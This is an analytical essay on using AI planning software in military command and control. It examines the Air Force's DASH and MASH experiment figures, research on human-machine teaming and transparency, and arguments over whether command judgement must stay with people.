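| DASH, reported September 2026 | Problems with no perfect answer | No figure | No figure | No figure |

DASH 1 compared people working alone with people using the software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a combat scenario unaided, then tackled a similar one with tools from four companies and the military coders. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as the people had alone, but it also responded to more than twice as many problems, so it produced less than one and a half times as many valid solutions per problem. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because the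 battle managers had already worked through one scenario before they got the software.

Even the speed of the machines in DASH 2 is unclear. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that they made recommendations 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, described ten plans in about eight seconds, compared with three plans in 16 minutes for people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that this is 120 times faster for the whole set, or 400 times faster per plan. Ohlund may have included the time people spent on the machine's output, but he did not explain the figure in his published remarks.

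Two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. The Air Force did not report how many of these differed in ways that would matter to a commander. Fifty plans that send the same aircraft to the same target at slightly different times are effectively one option. At that pace, people would have about three minutes per problem, and it is unclear whether they could review so many options. The software ranked its solutions by the commander's intent, so anyone who looked only at the top five of 300 would have relied on the software to eliminate the other 295.

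Software that generates 30 times as many options as people do also generates 30 times as many errors, if both get the same share wrong. About 70% of one company's recommendations in DASH 2 were valid, and at that rate about 90 of 300 would be wrong. Ohlund estimated that a single change to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%, but the company did not make the change during the test.

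The errors were also hard to spot. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude said the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor when cloud would block the sensor. Such a plan could pass every check on fuel, range and timing, and a battle manager would need to know the weapon to see the problem. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks, and expected later versions to do better. He also thought that, for the foreseeable future, people would have to confirm the plans.

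### Testing the DASH 3 figures

DASH 3 produced the most impressive result. Six companies and a military team wrote software that generated full plans, and operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked on the same kinds of problem. The best system scored 97%, and the human operators as a group scored 48%. The Air Force has not released figures for the other systems or for the best human crew, so outsiders cannot compare the best system with the best crew, or the average system with the average crew.

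Picking the best system after the test also favours the machines, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as quality. Suppose all seven systems really produced viable plans 85% of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each. By chance alone, the top system would score about 93% on average. With thousands of plans, luck would hardly matter. The Air Force's release does not include the number of plans scored.

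The human operators also worked under difficult conditions, as Ohlund acknowledged to Breaking Defense. His team deliberately put them under time pressure and outside their normal training, giving them an hour to solve problems that spanned air, space, sea and cyber operations. Most knew only air operations, and one had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. To keep the event unclassified, the organisers replaced the operators' usual networks and data with approximations. The operators forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, whereas the best software retained all of it.

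This is still a fair test of one situation that staffs may well face in a real war, an unfamiliar problem with too little time. Software that stores every missile's range would help them there. But the 48% does not measure how well an experienced crew plans the missions it trains for, and a headquarters would need that comparison before relying on the software for ordinary work.

The reported planning times leave out the human work of preparing the data. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The company with the best result had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages before its software used them. Somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the data changed. Ohlund's claim of "up to 90% faster" is also imprecise,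 since a fall from 19 minutes to under one minute is a cut of about 95%.

The test did not fully include weather either. According to DVIDS, the simulation could not handle it properly, so staff introduced effects such as closed airfields and delays by hand. The software in DASH 2 had had trouble with cloud and infrared sensors, so the 97% comes from a test that may not have covered a known weakness. Ohlund said weather had not been a primary focus, but the commander of the squadron that hosted the test told SIGNAL Media that it had been a key one.

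The largest gap is that the release on DASH 3 does not define its phrase "viable and tactically valid". It also gives no scoring rules and does not identify the judges or state whether they knew which plans came from a machine. The Air Force's releases on the other rounds give no scoring rules either. In DASH 2, the service's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators' performance and workload, but the release gives only the conclusion that AI can speed up decisions while people stay at the centre. The team that leads the programme also led the experiments and announced the results, which is normal for an early trial but makes independent checking more important.

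First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the machines' plans "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a good starting point. Her comment is compatible with the 97% figure, since she may have used a weaker system, and a plan can count as viable while still needing work. But it suggests that people will spend much of their time finishing plans, not just choosing between them. If it takes ten minutes to find and supply what a plan lacks, the full process takes more than ten minutes, however quickly the software drafts the plan.

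Ohlund himself told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use. His team counts 13 steps in producing a plan that units can carry out, and generating courses of action is only one of them. The other 12 could easily take up the time that the software saves.

### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026, MASH dealt with part of that problem by linking tools from three companies. The first tool listed possible actions, the second matched equipment to them, and the third built the plans. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote a program that let the tools exchange data, and operators used the same screen whichever tools were running. The Air Force could therefore replace one company's tool without rebuilding the rest.

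Linking the tools also lets errors pass from one to the next. If each of the three tools is right 90% of the time, and if their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, only about 73% of the plans will be free of error. If the first tool leaves out an action, it also removes every plan that depends on that action, much as the floor removed plan A before the commander saw it.

There is little public evidence from MASH. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the software it could complete five or six in that time. The team had also gained a week's practice, and developers sitting behind the operators had been changing the tools to suit them. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared in July. Ohlund said early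 trends resembled the previous successes, but he gave no viability figures.

In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley reports that the latest round gave crews harder problems that required trade-offs, and that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation. The crews did baseline runs and runs with the companies' software, and a program measured both in real time. The trade-offs come closer to the commander's choice at the river, where plan A is faster and plan B is safer for the town. Both plans could be viable, so counting viable plans would not show whether the software had helped her choose well. To find that out, the Air Force would have to record which plans commanders picked, with and without the software, and whether they still stood by those choices after seeing what followed. The September release includes no results of this kind.

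## The third view: design person and machine as one team

Suppose the commander at the river compares plans A and B on a clear display and picks B, which is slower but safer for the town. At 0530 a patrol radios that the river bank has turned to mud. The engineer officer takes the call, but nobody enters the report into the planning software, which still calculates the crossing time for firm ground. At 0540 the software sends the two drones watching the bank to follow a convoy, and nobody in the headquarters notices. The commander gave a good order and had a good display, but by 0600 she and the software are using different information about the river.

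Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, expect this sort of drift in any long operation. They argue that people and software must keep translating for each other, so engineers should design the exchanges between them along with the software. Endsley, who divided situational awareness into three levels, holds this view. So do Jessie Chen and other researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, the roboticist Matthew Johnson of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, and engineers at MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government.

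Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Army laboratory, distrust the usual way of dividing work, which gives machines whatever they do better and leaves people the rest. They argue that the division should depend on the task. Software can sort a night's drone footage faster than an analyst can, but the analyst may have to work out why forty trucks have stopped beside a school. If the work were divided only by who does it better, the software would get the footage even when an analyst was needed to interpret it.

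This also changes what counts as human control. Madison and colleagues write that pressing a button when a computer prompts you, without understanding the situation, is not meaningful control. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) treats control as a property of the whole team, so it depends on earlier decisions and the system's design as well as the final approval.

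### Repeating the order back

Madison and colleagues describe two routines that the US Army already uses to check that subordinates have understood an order. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they plan to carry it out, including routes, risks and timings. If a captain has been told to leave the town unharmed but plans to shell its pumping station, the back brief reveals the misunderstanding before anyone fires. Madison and colleagues partly blame the lack of face-to-face briefings for the confusion at Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, when an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit by mistake.

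Planning software could produce a back brief too. After processing the order, it might display:

> Town: no fire inside the marked boundary.
> Pumping station: outside the boundary, no limit applied.
> Deadline: Thursday, 1800.

The commander could correct the second line at once. But a captain's back brief is good evidence partly because the captain will also carry out the plan. With software, a language model may write the summary while a separate program calculates the plan, so a fluent summary could describe limits that the program never applied. Engineers can avoid this by generating each line from the constraints the program actually uses. The software still can't list a pumping station that is missing from its map, so somebody who knows the town has to read the brief.

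### Three levels of transparency

A back brief covers the plan before it starts, but once the drones are moving, the staff also need to follow what the software is doing. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) at the Army laboratory, proposed a model for this. According to Chen's slides for the National Academies, they define agent transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand a system's "intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process". The model applies Endsley's three levels to the machine because an operator can understand the enemy and still be surprised by her own drones.

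Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency for human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe the levels as current actions and plans, reasoning, and projected outcomes. For the two drones at the river, the display might show:

- **Level 1, what the system is doing:** Two drones are leaving the river bank for the north road.
- **Level 2, why:** A report at 0535 identified fuel trucks on the road. The last report from the bank arrived at midnight.
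- **Level 3, what it expects:** The drones will reach the road in 6 minutes. The bank will go unwatched for about 40 minutes, or anywhere from 25 to 70 depending on the convoy's speed.

With only the first level, the engineer officer would see the drones leave and might assume that the software had good reason to treat the bank as safe. The second level would show her that the software lacks the patrol's 0530 report. The third would show her that the drones could be away for 40 to 70 minutes. The range matters because an enemy platoon that needs an hour to reach the bank would arrive after the drones return if they are away for 40 minutes, but before they return if they are away for 70.

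More levels also take more time to read, and the second level is useful only to the extent that the displayed reason matches the real calculation. Chen and colleagues report that operators performed better as systems became more transparent, but *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* found that adding uncertainty to the display did not raise operators' trust any further.

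### What the software needs to know about the person

Transparency lets the officer discover that a report is missing, but she still has to get it into the software. In 2018 Chen and colleagues extended their model to cover two-way communication. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* argues that this becomes necessary as systems develop from tools into "artificial teammates". The software then needs some representation of the person, including her goals, current task and workload.

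The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), MITRE's handbook for developers, gives some simple examples of such teamwork. In one, a drone system senses an operator's hands on the controls and infers that he is about to fly the drone manually. In another, an assistant immediately warns an operator that he has missed a critical step in a life-critical process, but waits two minutes, until the process is over, to report new sensor data. In a third, the weather changes while one operator has eight drone missions to replan, and the software announces that it will start calculating new routes for him to review.

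Inferring what a commander wants is much harder. Suppose she picks the safer of two plans twice because the faster one needs a ford that has flooded. Software that learns from her choices might conclude that she now gives civilian safety more weight, and start ranking slow plans first. She would see a different list without knowing why. A display that read "Civilian safety weight raised to 0.3 after your last two choices" would let her cancel the change. The software therefore needs to show the commander its model of her as clearly as it shows its model of the enemy.

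Designers also have to decide when the machine should ask. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* summarises 2019 work by Michael Barnes and colleagues, who listed capturing shared intent and finding a natural rhythm for offering and requesting information among the main challenges. Software that asks the commander to confirm her priorities every five minutes adds to her workload, but if it asks only once a day, it may plan all afternoon on priorities she gave up at noon.

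### Who can do, see and redirect what

Johnson and his colleagues developed interdependence analysis to help designers decide which of these exchanges a given job requires. Their 2011 paper on the underlying idea, which MITRE's guide cites, is subtitled "Interdependence must shape autonomy". They mean that engineers should work out how team members will rely on one another before deciding how much a machine should do alone.

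The analyst splits a job into parts and rates each member's ability to do each part: alone and reliably, alone but not always reliably, only with help, or not at all. She then rates whether anyone else could help, and whether that help is essential or would merely make the work faster or more reliable. Finally, she works out what each side must be able to see, predict and redirect for the help to arrive. A simplified analysis of choosing a crossing site might look like this:

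| Part of the job | Software | Engineer officer | What the interface needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| List possible sites | Can do it, but its map omits some fords | Can add fords she knows | A way to add a site |
| Judge whether the bank will bear tanks | Needs help, because its soil data is three years old | Can do it once a patrol reports | The age of the soil data, and a field for the patrol's findings |
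| Calculate the crossing time | Can do it reliably | Can do it by hand in an hour | The assumed speed of each vehicle |
| Decide whether sparing the town is worth a day's delay | Cannot do it | Cannot do it, and must ask the commander | A pause, and a comparison of delay and harm |

The second row would have prevented the problem at 0530. It shows that the software can't judge the bank unless someone enters the patrol's report, so the interface needs an obvious place to do that. A designer who asked only whether the software could calculate crossing times would have answered yes and missed this dependence.

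The analysis also shows where a team has a backup and where it doesn't. If the software fails, the officer can calculate the crossing time by hand in an hour, but nobody can judge the bank if the patrol doesn't come back. The brigade might therefore send a second patrol, which may help the plan more than a better algorithm would.

Madison and colleagues expect headquarters with advanced AI to need fewer people. Interdependence analysis is a way to test such a cut in advance. For example, removing the engineer officer would save one post but leave nobody who can do the work in the second row. Madison and colleagues also recommend "team design patterns", which are reusable routines for sharing work between people and machines. In one pattern for the river, whenever the water level changes, the software could propose a site, the officer could check the ground, and the software could then recalculate.

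The method's weakness is that its ratings are judgements. An analyst who believes the soil data is current will rate the software as reliable, and the table will show no need for the patrol. Ratings also go out of date as software improves, and a team that has trained with one version may have to repeat the analysis for the next.

### Three requirements for one planning tool

MITRE's engineers tried to turn research of this kind into instructions for people who build and buy military software. For *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* (McDermott, Walker and colleagues, 2017), they sorted through 76 papers, summarised 39 and grouped the advice under ten themes. They observed that users and designers talked about concepts like transparency, but it was unclear what these meant as design requirements. Their 2018 guide contains the requirements and a method for adapting them,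 which starts with interviewing at least three to five experienced users in each role.

Three of the themes fit the planning tool closely. Observability means people can see what the software is doing and what its results are based on. Predictability means they can tell what it will do next, and directability means they can redirect or overrule it. The table adapts each theme to the river and adds a test that an engineer could run.

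| Theme | Requirement for the river tool | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | For each plan, the tool shall show the reports it used, the age of each report and any limit that removed the plan from the list | A planner can name the limit that plan A missed, and by how much, within a minute |
| Predictability | The tool shall show in advance which events will make it replan, which units' orders would change and the likely range of new crossing times | Shown ten events, planners correctly say in at least nine cases whether the tool will replan |
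| Directability | A planner shall be able to lock parts of a plan, correct the tool's data and have it replan the rest | After a planner locks the mill bridge and closes a creek bed, no new plan moves the bridge or crosses the creek |

Under the first requirement, the commander would learn that the safety floor had ruled out plan A, and by how narrow a margin. Army planners interviewed for the guide similarly wanted to trace how the software had derived a target and to know whether a position came from military or commercial GPS.

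The second requirement prevents surprises like the drones leaving the bank. The guide's best example of predictability is Auto-GCAS, which takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. As the moment to take over approaches, two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other, and the system acts when their tips touch. The pilot can therefore see, without reading any text, how long he has left to act himself.

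For the third requirement, the guide quotes an interview about an intelligence officer who knows that a dry creek bed becomes impassable after three days of rain. He needs to be able to overrule the software if it routes trucks along the creek bed. Being able to lock the bridge's location in the plan matters just as much, because software that recalculates everything could also move the bridge when the creek is closed, after the engineers have started building it.

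These requirements can conflict with each other and with the time available. If the tool draws on 300 reports and displays the age of every one, it satisfies the first requirement but may hide the one report that matters. The guide addresses this problem under a separate theme, directing attention. One interviewee wanted a change of orders that affects only the artillery to alert only the artillery section. The guide also warns that its general requirements may contradict each other, because no single system needs all of them.

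In July 2017, MITRE used its themes as a checklist to evaluate Advanced IMPACT, a prototype that lets operators direct several unmanned vehicles by calling plays. The checklist exposed faults that might not have shown up in a count of successful missions. A progress bar showed clearly what the software was working on, but plays that the software started itself appeared on the screen without explanation, and the operator had to investigate why. Operators could quickly pause or cancel a play, but moving vehicles from one play to another was slow. A vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until the operator noticed.

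That is a useful list of repairs, but it doesn't show that tools built to MITRE's requirements lead to better decisions. The requirements come from published advice, some of which rests on experiments with aircraft and robots. To measure the requirements' value in a headquarters, researchers would have to compare staffs using the same planning tool with and without the added features.

### Measuring what the team shares

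Such a comparison needs a measure of whether the staff's picture of the situation matched the software's. Daronnat (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, notes that researchers often measure how much information a person has processed at a given moment. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, developed in the 1980s, does this by interrupting a simulation.

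1. Researchers prepare questions on what the person needs to know for the task, covering all three levels of awareness. At the river, these might be "Which bridges are standing?", "Can the bank bear tanks?" and "When will the enemy reach the town?"
2. They freeze the simulation at a moment the participants can't foresee and blank the screens.
3. The participants answer from memory.
4. The researchers score the answers against the simulator's record of what was true at that moment, then restart the exercise.

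Researchers can extend the method to a human-machine team by taking the software's answers to the same questions from the data it held at the freeze. Suppose that, out of 10 questions, the officer gets 8 right, the software gets 7 right, and both are right on 6.

| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Officer wrong | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

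The officer and the software give the same answer to the one question they both get wrong. Both place the enemy's bridging unit north of the town because they rely on the same old report. They agree on 7 questions, but only 6 of those shared answers are correct. A researcher who measured only agreement would count the shared mistake as a success. The officer might also mistake agreement for accuracy during an operation, because the software's answer would seem to confirm her own.

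The table also shows how much the team could gain from better communication. The officer and the software disagree on three questions. If she always kept her own answer, the team would finish with 8 right, and if she always accepted the software's, it would finish with 7. With perfectly calibrated trust, she would accept the software's answer only on the one question where it was right and she was wrong, and the team would reach 9. Discussion between the two would not correct the tenth answer, which needs a new report.

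A shared score of 6 isn't evidence that the two communicate well, either. If the officer and the software had never exchanged information, and their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on an average of 5.6 of the ten questions (0.8 × 0.7 × 10). Researchers would need many more questions and freezes to tell whether the two communicate well or are just competent separately.

They would also have to choose the questions carefully. Shared situational awareness covers only what both members need, so the officer doesn't need to know the battery level of every drone. Madison and colleagues reflect this in their design for a command interface, OpsVision, which has one mode for each officer's own work and another for combining the results. Some questions also matter more than others, so knowing the names of six villages doesn't make up for being wrong about the enemy's bridge.

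Freezing has its own drawbacks. It tests memory, so an officer who could find the answer on her screen in two seconds scores the same as one who doesn't know where to look. It also depends on a simulator that holds the true answers. In a real operation nobody has that record, so staffs can measure only how closely they agree with the software.

### The dispute over "teammate"

Critics such as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman object to thinking of machines as teammates. He argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers should aim instead for powerful tools under human control. Unlike a human teammate, planning software does not understand why the town matters, cannot refuse an unlawful order and is not accountable for what it does. An officer who thinks of it as a colleague may assume that it would have mentioned the pumping station if there had been a problem.

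Supporters of teaming sometimes invite this criticism. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey led by Dian Chen of Virginia Tech, states that machines must act as "effective teammates rather than mere tools". MITRE's interview guide has interviewers ask users what they would want from an intelligent digital team member like C-3PO, the talking robot in *Star Wars*, and then what they would not want it to do. The second question at least makes users think about limits.

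Supporters of this view reply that good team design aims for calibrated trust and keeps the person in charge. McDermott and colleagues tell designers to seek appropriate trust rather than greater trust. For example, if an automatic landing system is certified for crosswinds of up to 10 knots, its design should make clear to the pilot that he can't rely on it in stronger winds. Their guide also requires that automation "always retains a subordinate position to the operator", and it holds people accountable for the system's performance. On this account, a machine teammate is more like a closely supervised junior than an equal colleague.

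The guide allows exceptions to this rule, advising designers to consider giving automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions. Auto-GCAS needs that authority because a pilot who has lost consciousness can't approve the manoeuvre that saves him. A pilot would almost always want the aircraft pulled away from the ground. Deciding whether to strike a vehicle beside a school is much harder, and a shortage of time doesn't make the two cases alike.

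The reply defends the design methods well but the word only weakly. Calling the software a tool would not change any row of the interdependence table. The word is also especially risky now that language models can speak like staff officers. A captain who gives a crisp back brief has usually understood the order, but a language model can produce an equally crisp one even if the planning program hasn't applied the order. Researchers could test the objection by giving two groups the same software, describing it to one group as a teammate and to the other as a tool, and counting how often each group follows the software's wrong recommendations.

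### NATO's workshop on "true teaming"

NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE), which advises the alliance on how to run its headquarters, took up the idea at a workshop during its Rotterdam conference in November 2025. A research group presented its paper, and participants then discussed in small groups what to do about it. C2COE's *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* followed in January 2026. C2COE's *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level* describes the research group's aim as "true teaming", in which people interpret, adapt and stay in control while machines learn and adapt alongside them.

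The participants concluded that the main obstacles lie in people and organisations. They called for a full change of culture and for training in "system literacy", which includes being able to question a machine's output. They believed that trust builds only over time and that staff must keep practising the skills that machines take over. They also wanted headquarters to replace a fixed division of tasks with one that depends on performance, to run wargames with the new tools and structures, and to start now instead of waiting for finished systems.

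The workshop did not test these conclusions, which are the opinions of people who had just heard the organisers' case. Some of the proposals also conflict with the rest of this view. The research group wants machines to learn from the preferences of their human teams, but MITRE's guide requires software to match its operator's expectations under all circumstances. A tool that adjusts its rankings overnight may suit the staff better but behave in ways they don't expect the next morning. The group also suggests that authority could shift between people and machines where appropriate. If that had happened at the river at 0540, the headquarters would have needed a record of which person or machine had the authority to move the drones.

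The research group did identify the danger in the tenth question, where the officer and the software shared a mistake. It warns of "over-alignment and cognitive convergence", meaning that people and machines that keep adapting to each other may come to agree for bad reasons. It proposes regular checks by an outside source and practice with unusual scenarios. At the river, a second source of reconnaissance might have shown that the enemy's bridging unit had moved.

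One participant went further than the recommendations and asked, "What is it exactly that humans can do better?" The centre's account describes this as an interesting counter-question but includes no answer.

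## Judgement that cannot be written down in advance

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, who studies military technology at Georgia Tech, have an answer to the question from the NATO workshop: people are better at deciding what matters. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, expect AI to make this human work more important. Theirs is the strongest argument for the fourth view, that judgement must stay with people. It runs in four steps:

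1. A decision needs data, a prediction, a judgement and an action.
2. Machine learning makes prediction cheap.
3. When one good gets cheaper, the goods people use with it become more valuable, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter. Cheap prediction therefore raises the value of data and judgement.
4. War often supplies neither good data nor settled judgement.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, define prediction broadly as "the process of filling in missing information", which covers recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting an attack. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, extends the term to software that writes text and computer code, because it also works by statistical prediction. Judgement means deciding which possible outcomes are better and by how much. A weather forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether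 to carry an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying it.

As an example of the third step, suppose the river brigade keeps a battalion in reserve. Moving it up to the bridge for a night always uses fuel and deprives the soldiers of sleep, but if the enemy attacks while the battalion is away from the bridge, the brigade loses the bridge. A commander who considers losing the bridge ten times as bad as a wasted move should move the battalion whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%. One who considers it only twice as bad should wait until the chance is above 50%.

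Suppose two commanders disagree about how bad losing the bridge would be. If they know only that the enemy attacks on 5% of nights, both leave the battalion where it is. Now suppose software can identify the one night in nine when the chance of attack is about 30%, and the chance on other nights is 2%. On the higher-risk nights, the commander who thinks the loss would be worse moves the battalion and the other doesn't. With the better forecast, the right decision depends on how bad losing the bridge would be.

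This effect has limits. If the software could predict with certainty which nights would bring an attack, both commanders would move the battalion only on those nights, and their disagreement would again make no difference. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), which sets out the formal theory behind the argument, adds that better prediction raises the value of judgement only while judgement is not too difficult. Forecasts in war are rarely close to certain, so the third step probably holds for most military decisions.

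The fourth step relies on a comparison with business. Self-driving trucks at the mining company Rio Tinto work well because maps and traffic data are plentiful and predictable, according to Georgia Tech's account of the research. The trucks need little human help unless something blocks the road. In war, an enemy blocks roads on purpose, hides vehicles and changes methods when they stop working. A mining company's managers also broadly agree on what the trucks are for, whereas a general, an allied government and a local mayor may disagree about how much a river crossing matters.

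In 2017, Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell published eight conditions under which machine learning works well. Lindsay's 2023 article compares them with the account of war by Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*. Only one condition, a tolerance for error, looks easier to meet in war. Most of the others are harder to meet because feedback is unclear, patterns keep changing and commanders must explain their decisions. The condition that a task should not need long chains of reasoning based on common sense is less convincing now, because software has since drafted whole battle plans in the Air Force's experiments.

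### Four kinds of task

In a 2020 paper, Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data is available and how clear the judgement is. The table applies their scheme to the river brigade.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Automate: ordering fuel | Automation is risky: a munition that finds its own targets |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and software work together: planning the crossing | People decide: whether to accept a ceasefire |

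The brigade has years of records on fuel, and everyone agrees that its tanks should not run out, so software can place the orders. The munition has an equally clear goal, which is to destroy missile launchers. But if its designers had only a few dozen pictures of this enemy's launchers, it may mistake a timber lorry for one and attack it. A clear goal can make such a task look easier to automate than it is.

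Planning the crossing involves plenty of data, such as drone footage and soil surveys, but the commander still has to weigh the town against the deadline. Somebody must also notice when data are no longer relevant, such as a soil survey after a week of rain. Goldfarb and Lindsay recommend using software to support this work, with a lot of human effort to guide and check it. Supporters of the fourth view can therefore use planning software, as long as people still rank the outcomes.

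A ceasefire offer has few useful precedents, and people on the same side may disagree about what they are fighting for. Goldfarb and Lindsay applied their argument to Ukraine in *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest. They attribute Russia's intelligence failures before the invasion more to insular leaders than to poor data, and say better predictions would not have helped those leaders.

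The clarity of judgement also affects who decides. If one rule covers thousands of cases, a commander can set it once, which concentrates authority at the top, but if each prediction needs a fresh judgement, authority moves down to the people who see the predictions. In medicine, some diagnoses determine the treatment, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies from patient to patient, so a doctor has to decide. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect military authority to move down similarly, with junior soldiers judging the software's data and the local politics. If headquarters shrink, as Madison and colleagues expect, the people who remain will need more education.

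Tasks can also move from one category to another. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an enemy to change any problem that software has become good at solving. If the enemy starts disguising launchers as timber lorries, the munition's old pictures lose most of their value at once. Even ordering fuel becomes a hard decision when refugees fill the only road. The political scientist James Johnson doubts that sorting by task would contain the effects of AI, because automated tactical decisions would still influence strategy.

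The line between prediction and judgement is not firm either. According to an essay on CSIS's nuclear network, it is likely to blur as commanders come to depend on AI. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes one way this can happen. An AI agent that chooses which sources to consult influences the decision, because its choice determines what information the commander has. If the agent looks up bridges but not waterworks, nobody at the brigade will consider the town's water supply, even though a person makes the final decision.

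### Where judgement comes from

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument requires a supply of people with good judgement. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that reliance on AI will reduce that supply. They start from Clausewitz's *coup d'œil* (French for "glance"), the ability to take in a confused situation quickly and see what to do. Clausewitz thought it was partly a gift, but they emphasise that officers develop it through education, experience and repeated practice in making their own decisions.

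They identify three threats to this practice. The first is automation bias. A lieutenant who accepts the software's choice of crossing site every week may never learn to assess a river bank. The second is "algorithmic monoculture", in which many headquarters rely on similar models and fewer people notice what those models miss. The third, which they call "delegated infopolitik", is that designers build political and ethical choices into software where commanders cannot see them, such as how much weight a contractor gives to civilian safety.

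Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. This is evidence of how people behave while using the software, but it doesn't show that years of use make them worse at deciding without it. Measurements of lost skill among pilots and doctors are more direct evidence on that question.

If relying on software does erode officers' judgement, armies could protect it through regular practice without having officers make every decision themselves. For example, a brigade could let software plan most of its training exercises and have officers plan every fifth one unaided. The risk of erosion matters only if armies will still need human judgement.

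### Subordinates also work from incomplete orders

A captain who finds the planned ford flooded has only a few written sentences to guide him, and they don't list everything his commander values. Critics can ask why such incomplete instructions are enough for him but not for software.

Human subordinates set a lower standard than one might expect. In a simulation described in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) found that junior commanders matched their senior commander's intent in only 34% of situations, although the military has set methods for communicating it. A mismatch is not always a mistake, since a captain may decide better than his superior would have, but the result shows that trained officers cannot count on knowing what their commander would want.

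How much this weakens the fourth view depends on why its supporters think judgement must stay with people. They tend to treat three separate claims as one: that judgement is tacit, that people make it only when the case arises, and that someone must be accountable for it.

Tacit knowledge is what people can use but cannot fully put into words, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, warns in *The Pentagon wants ‘decision advantage.’ Is that enough?* (Military Times, 2026) that the generation that fought after 9/11 is taking such knowledge into retirement. He doubts that doctrine or lessons-learned databases can fully capture an instinct for how fast a situation can deteriorate.

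Captains pick up this sort of knowledge by working with people who have it, without anyone writing it down. Machines can learn some of it too. Early AI followed written rules and was bad at recognising images, which people do easily without being able to explain how. Machine learning succeeded by learning from examples instead. The claim that judgement is tacit is therefore a good objection to lists of rules but a weaker one to systems that learn. It still has some force against those systems because they would need many examples of command decisions and their results, and wars are rare and differ a great deal.

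Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also want commanders to record their reasoning in "narrative audits" that others can examine. This assumes that officers can express much of their judgement in words once they have made it.

That is compatible with the claim that people make judgements only when the case arises. Agrawal and colleagues assume that judgement takes effort, because somebody has to work out what each action would be worth in each possible situation. Suppose a crossing can vary in ten yes-or-no ways, such as whether the ford has flooded or the town is empty. That makes 1,024 situations, and thinking about each for a minute would take about 17 hours. With 20 such differences, it would take about two years without a break. A commander who waits has to think only about the situation she faces. A weight or a floor covers every situation, but it may be wrong for the one that occurs.

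Lindsay recalls that in the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel on the software for the Reagan administration's missile shield. The shield's programmers would have had to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle. Militaries usually handle such surprises by repairing software in the field, and Parnas described programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs and very little for human judgement, so a commander who refused to set any rules in advance might have no say at all.

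The captain at the ford can judge the case when it arises because he is there. The Defence Horizon Journal's *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* criticises NATO's definition of mission command for implying that a superior delegates only the execution of a plan. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which compares the doctrine of several Western armies, describes disciplined initiative as a subordinate's duty to act towards the desired end state. So the captain has to make new judgements on the commander's behalf as well as carry out the plan. This shows that somebody or something at the ford needs good judgement, but software would meet that need if it weighed new cases as well as the captain.

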